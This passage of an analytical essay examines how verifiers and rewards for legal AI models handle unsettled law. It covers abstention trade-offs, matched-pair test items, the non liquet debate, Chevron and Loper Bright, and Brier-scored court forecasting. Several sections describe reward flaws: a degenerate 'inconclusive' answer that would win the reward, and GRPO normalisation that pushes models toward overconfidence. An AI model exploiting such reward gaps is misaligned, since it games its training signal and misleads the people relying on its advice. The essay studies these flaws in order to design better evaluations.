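Equal penalties would not reflect that difference. If every correct choice earned 1 and every wrong one lost 1, the average reward would be twice the accuracy, minus 1. Demir argues that a wrong citation can lead to court sanctions, while an unnecessary abstention only means that a lawyer has to look something up. When he accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 per cent, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0 to 12.7 per cent. Requiring agreement is therefore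 better if a wrong citation is at least 1.1 times as harmful as an unnecessary review. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of the real ratio.

In a small training experiment in the same study, supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled items, some with the right holding removed, cut an 8-billion-parameter model's false abstentions from 58.1 to 7.2 per cent but raised its wrong picks from 21.8 to 38.1 per cent. The model still became much better at distinguishing items with a right holding from items without one. The chance that it gave a higher probability of "none" to an item without a right holding than to an item with one rose from 66 to 89 per cent. A different threshold for abstaining could therefore turn some of the new wrong picks into abstentions.

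None of this tests open law. The court cited the case for one particular holding, so "none of these" is the right answer to a determinate question. Demir also notes that authority can be missing for other reasons, such as a later court overruling the case.

### When the facts are missing

Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested whether models notice missing facts in claims for unemployment insurance. Working with Colorado's labour department, they wrote 250 questions and withheld one or more critical facts from 56 per cent of them. The right response to these is "inconclusive". Each model received the same statutes and official guidance. The percentages of correct responses were:

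| Model | Complete cases, standard prompt | Incomplete cases, standard prompt | Complete cases, detailed prompt | Incomplete cases, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 8 | 90 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 | 90 | 15 | 88 | 65 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85 | 30 | 68 | 90 |

The detailed prompt told the models to withhold a decision if critical information was missing. GPT 5.2 withheld too often and got far fewer of the complete cases right. Sonnet improved on both complete and incomplete cases, so the trade-off isn't inevitable, but Sonnet still decided more than half of the incomplete cases.

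A program that always replied "inconclusive" would score 56 per cent on this set, more than any of the models scored with the standard prompt. Training on the set under the two-verdict scheme would be risky, because that reply would earn the reward on more than half of the questions.

Afane and colleagues got the best balance, 89 per cent accuracy on both kinds of case, by splitting the work into three model calls. The first lists the legal requirements, the second checks each one against the stated facts, and the third reviews the result and decides whether any gap could change the outcome. Merging the second and third calls lowered accuracy on incomplete cases to 70 per cent. They did all of this by prompting, without changing any model's weights.

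Cases with a single missing fact were especially hard. With the standard prompt, Sonnet recognised only 7 per cent of them, while GPT 5.2 recognised 70 per cent of the cases with four missing facts. This supports using matched pairs, which require a model to detect exactly one difference.

Afane and colleagues state that they study insufficient facts and leave ambiguity in the rules aside. Their method checks whether the facts satisfy each requirement, so it has no separate result for a case with complete facts and unsettled law. In one of their cases, a worker quits after a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. She qualifies only if the cut was unreasonable and she objected to it. A test of both problems could use three versions of her claim:

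| Version | Right response |
|---|---|
| All the facts, and binding authority that such a cut is unreasonable | Eligible |
| The same, but without saying whether she objected | Ask whether she objected |
| All the facts, but two appeal rulings that conflict on such cuts, neither of them binding | The law is open |

In the third version, a model that has learned only to look for missing facts might well ask another question, although no further fact about the worker would settle her claim.

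## The case for choosing one reading or forecasting the court

The labour department has to pay or refuse the claim of the worker whose pay was cut, even if "the law is open" is an accurate answer to her. If she appeals, a judge has to adopt one of the two readings. One could therefore argue that a legal model should learn to choose, as courts do. A client might also object that she has to act before any court rules, so she cares less about which readings are permissible than about which one will probably win.

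### The duty to decide

Under article 4 of the French Civil Code, reproduced in its original 1803 version in Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023), a judge who refuses to decide because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can be prosecuted for denial of justice. Under such a rule, a court in a region without a ruling on scooters must charge the owner either $150 or nothing. If every case that reaches judgment ends with one result, a reader who answers "open" has arguably stopped too early, and a verifier that rewards that answer teaches a model to do the same.

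But article 4 assumes that the law can be silent or obscure, and only forbids judges to use this as an excuse for refusing to decide. Judges fulfil that duty whether they charge $150 for the scooter or nothing, so the duty is compatible with listing both results as permitted.

International lawyers dispute whether a court may ever declare *non liquet* ("it is not clear"). The best-known modern example is the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The Court found that the threat or use would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but it could not "conclude definitively" whether either would be lawful in extreme self-defence, with the survival of a state at stake. The judges split seven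 to seven on this finding, and the President's casting vote carried it.

Judge Higgins, one of the seven opponents, called the finding effectively a non liquet (Higgins, 1996, *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins*). She thought the Court was inconsistent in rejecting the complaint that the question was too vague and then leaving the central issue unanswered because the law was uncertain. She argued that broadly stated principles do not justify a non liquet, because applying them is a court's job. She also criticised the Court for never systematically applying the law of armed conflict to nuclear weapons. The same criticism applies to a model that outputs "open" without analysing the question, and it supports requiring reasons for the verdict.

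*Declaration of Judge Vereshchetin* (1996) defends the finding the judge had voted for. He pointed out that the debate over non liquet had almost entirely concerned cases where a court must settle a dispute between parties. He argued that a court that finds a gap in the law while giving an advisory opinion "ought merely to state this", without filling it. He quoted Hersch Lauterpacht, a strong opponent of non liquet, who accepted that apparent indecision in an advisory opinion can be better than "deceptive clarity".

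Vereshchetin's distinction seems right for a verifier, which doesn't decide cases but trains a model to advise. It would be less convincing if an agency let the model decide claims. In that case, an answer could say that the law is open, choose a reading and give reasons for the choice, and the verifier could still check the statement that the law is open against its label.

The seven judges who opposed the finding also disagreed with one another. Three of them had voted against the Court's separate finding that no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons exists, while Higgins had voted for it. All seven rejected the label "the law does not settle this", but they did not agree on what the law was, which is some evidence that the label was right.

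### From permissible readings to the best one

For forty years, US courts used a test that could accept several readings of one statute. *Chevron* (1984) concerned a rule of the Environmental Protection Agency. The rule let states treat all the polluting devices in one industrial grouping as a single "stationary source", as if they stood under a bubble. The Supreme Court upheld it with a test in two steps:

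1. If Congress had directly addressed the precise question, the court applied Congress's answer.
2. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court accepted any permissible reading by the agency, even one the court would not have chosen itself.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Six justices held that courts must use their own judgment to find a statute's "single, best meaning". In their view, only the best reading is permissible.

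Suppose the park ordinance were a federal statute, and the agency in charge first counted electric scooters as vehicles and later exempted them. Under *Chevron*, a court could have upheld the $150 charge one year and its removal the next. Under *Loper Bright*, the court has to decide which reading is better, and the agency's other position is unlawful.

The opinion contains two strong arguments for listing only one answer in the key. The majority considered ambiguity too subjective to be a test, since one judge may see it everywhere and another nowhere. People who label questions as open face the same problem. The majority also objected that a court that stops at ambiguity gives up before it has finished interpreting. The Regulatory Review's commentary *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024) notes that this reasoning depends on the premise that every statute has a single best reading. If it does,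 at least one entry in the key {$150, $0} is wrong.

The holding doesn't bind a verifier, because it interprets the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how courts review what agencies do. The premise matters more, because it is a claim about law in general. But the majority describes the best reading as the one the court would reach after using every interpretive tool. If no court has ruled on scooters, that description helps someone writing an answer key no more than Dworkin's right-answer thesis does. The decision also didn't end disagreement among judges, as the circuit splits of 2025 show. According to *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026), it left many questions of method unresolved, including exactly what "independent judgment" requires.

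*Loper Bright* also leaves room for sets of permitted results. Congress often gives an agency discretion with words like "appropriate" or "reasonable". The best reading of such a statute is that the agency may choose, and the court only enforces the limits. The warden's power to set a charge for trailers is this kind of discretion.

The decision gives a reason to word open answers carefully. An answer such as "No court has settled this here, and the charge is $150 or nothing depending on the reading" is true whether or not one reading is best.

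### A probability for each outcome

Suppose an owner in the East, where no court has ruled, receives a $150 bill for her scooter, and the council offers to settle for $90. If a court has a 70 per cent chance of upholding the charge, fighting it would cost her $105 on average, before legal fees, and she should probably settle. If the chance is 40 per cent, fighting would cost her $60 on average, and she should consider refusing. The list {$150, $0} is the same in both cases, so she can't use it to decide whether to settle.

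A verifier can reward forecasts once the result is known. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast general events, not court cases, and rewards each forecast with its negative Brier score. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training and testing forecasters, adds up the squared differences between forecast and result over all possible outcomes. The total runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome.

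For question C in the East, a forecast of 70 per cent for $150 and 30 per cent for $0 scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if the court charges $150, and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it charges nothing. Lower is better. If the true chance of a $150 ruling is 70 per cent, the possible forecasts compare as follows:

| Forecast | Court charges $150 | Court charges nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150: 100% | 0 | 2 | 0.60 |
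| $150: 90%, $0: 10% | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.50 |
| $150: 70%, $0: 30% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| $150: 60%, $0: 30%, $300: 10% | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| $150: 50%, $0: 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The honest forecast has the best average score. Complete confidence in the likelier result scores worse than splitting the probability evenly, but a verifier that checked only the predicted result would reward the confident answer most. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) reports that rewarding correctness alone does not penalise overconfidence. The fourth row shows a weakness of the Brier score, which worsens by only 0.02 when a forecast puts 10 per cent on $300, an amount that no reading of the ordinance supports.

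Forecasting also changes the incentive to abstain. One version of the reward in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* deducts 0.25 for a missing forecast, the same as for a forecast of 50 per cent. A forecast equal to the event's true probability q loses q(1 − q) on average, which is at most 0.25, so a well-calibrated model can't gain by abstaining. An overconfident model can, because a forecast of 95 per cent loses 0.36 on average when the true chance is 60 per cent.

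GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo the incentive for honesty. Suppose four of a group's eight forecasts give the $150 ruling a 60 per cent chance and the other four give it 80 per cent. If the true chance is 70 per cent, both forecasts score 0.44 on average, so training should favour neither. After division, the 80 per cent forecasts get an advantage of +1 if the court charges $150 and −1 if it doesn't, which averages +0.4. The same calculation favours 100 per cent over 80, so training pushes the model towards certainty. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the 80 per cent forecasts get an advantage of +0.12 or −0.28, which averages 0.

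This may partly explain why, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), enough training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0 or 100 per cent, even though such training improved Brier scores by 5 to 10 per cent. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used Dr. GRPO to train a 120-billion-parameter model on questions from the news, with five different scoring rules. All five reward honest forecasts in theory, but the Brier reward produced the best Brier score and a logarithmic reward produced the best-calibrated probabilities. *AlphaBet* (October 2026) also uses the Brier score as its main reward. These experiments make the method credible for events in the news, where outcomes are much more plentiful than court rulings.

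### How well models forecast courts

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of expression. They tried three prompts on 22 cases. One gave little guidance, one set out the Court's steps of reasoning, and one had the model work out the steps from the Court's official guide.

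| Method | Correct rulings | Thoroughness of reasoning, rated by law students (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Little guidance | 82% | 3.95 |
| Steps set out by an expert | 77% | 4.45 |
| Official guide | 77% | 4.22 |
| Always answering "violation" | 77% | – |

The best prompt beat the fixed answer by one case. More thorough reasoning didn't improve the predictions, although 22 cases are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

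The study didn't ask for probabilities, which makes the model look better than a Brier score would. If each of its answers counted as a forecast of 100 per cent, the best prompt would score 0.36 on the two-outcome scale. Giving every case a 77 per cent chance of a violation would score 0.35, without reading any of them. (A forecaster would have to know that rate in advance.)

The task was also easier than advising a client. The model received the Court's summary of the facts, written after hearing both sides, and a list of the precedents the Court cited. Some of the judgments may have been in its training data, since the cases date from April 2025 onwards and its knowledge cutoff is the end of August.

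A model can reach higher accuracy without any legal reasoning. *DRAssist* (2025) describes an older statistical model by Guimerà and Sales-Pardo that correctly predicted 83 per cent of individual votes on the US Supreme Court. It used the votes of the other eight justices in the same case and the voting record of all nine, and ignored what the case was about. The model can't forecast a pending case, because nobody yet knows the other eight votes.

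### What rulings leave out

Few people would go to court over $150, so most forecasts about scooters would never receive a score. Those that did would come from unusual disputes. Suppose the council in the East bills 1,000 scooter owners and 990 pay. The other ten, who all ride light folding scooters, go to court, and eight win. A model trained on these rulings would put the chance of a $150 ruling at 20 per cent, which might be far too low for someone with a heavy seated scooter. Describing the scooter in the question wouldn't help much, because no case about a heavy one has reached judgment.

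The human rights cases have a similar bias. The Court first decides whether an application is admissible, and only admissible cases reach a ruling on the merits. We can therefore infer little from the 77 per cent violation rate about the chances of someone who is only thinking of applying.

Scores may also arrive too late or too rarely to be useful. A case can take years, and the first appeal ruling in the East would settle the question there, leaving only one outcome to judge the forecast by. A ruling of $0 wouldn't show that giving $150 a 70 per cent chance was a bad estimate. Outcomes of past cases are available immediately, but the model's training data may already include them.

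Even a perfect forecast differs from a statement of the law. The 70 per cent might mean that seven of the East's ten judges prefer the broad reading of "vehicle", which doesn't make that reading the better one. *The Judge Variable* (2025) challenges predictions that ignore which judge decides. A prediction that accounts for the judge would change if the case moved to another courtroom, even though the ordinance had not. On question A, a careful forecaster might give the $150 charge only a 97 per cent chance because courts sometimes make mistakes, but the law is still settled. If judges ruled more often against owners without a lawyer, an accurate forecaster would learn that too. An owner deciding whether to settle needs to know it, but the model should not present it as what the ordinance requires.

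The forecast therefore works best when added to the list of readings. The owner would get both from an answer such as "No court here has settled this. The charge is $150 or nothing, and I would put the chance of $150 at about 70 per cent." A verifier could score the list against its label straight away, but it could score the probability only if a court ruled. Until then, the owner would have to treat the 70 per cent as an untested estimate.

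### Convenient readings and hidden choices

The majority in *Loper Bright* complained that *Chevron* let agencies use ambiguity to change position as often as they liked. An "open" label could let anyone who consults a model do the same. Suppose a hire company charges customers $150 for leaving its scooters in the park, on the ground that they are "vehicles", but tells the council that they aren't. If a model labels the law "open", the company can cite that answer to support both positions. Model developers might also prefer "open" labels on duties that bind their own customers.

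A better answer makes this harder. It can identify the better-supported reading and what the company would owe if a court disagreed. It can also make clear that one reading must apply to all similar scooters, including the company's own.

A single-reading encoding carries a different risk, because the programmer's choice becomes the rule that users follow. Nanda and colleagues call this an "invisible interpretive choice" and argue that treaties often deliberately leave room for several readings. A paper by He and colleagues makes a similar point about models trained on written principles: what the model learns to comply with depends on how a person or another model interpreted those principles during training. Legislatures leave a record of their debates and appeal courts review how judges interpret the law, but a line of code that classifies scooters as vehicles may have neither safeguard.

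The hidden choice can also go uncorrected. If a model tells 1,000 owners in the East that they each owe $150, and they all pay, the council collects $150,000 based on a reading that no court there has adopted, and no case arises in which a judge could reject it. A convenient reading is more likely to provoke a dispute, since the council will probably challenge a company that refuses to pay. So the hidden choice seems more dangerous when the model advises the public.

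The balance is different when the model advises the stronger party. If the council learns privately that the law is open, it can bill some owners and spare others, and none of them will know that it had a choice. It would be fairer for the council to adopt one reading, publish it with reasons, and apply it to everyone until a court rules. An encoding with a single reading suits this, provided the owners can see which line decides their case and who wrote it. They should also be able to see when a duty that decides their case is labelled "open" and who labelled it, because wrongly marking a settled duty as open also changes what people believe they owe.
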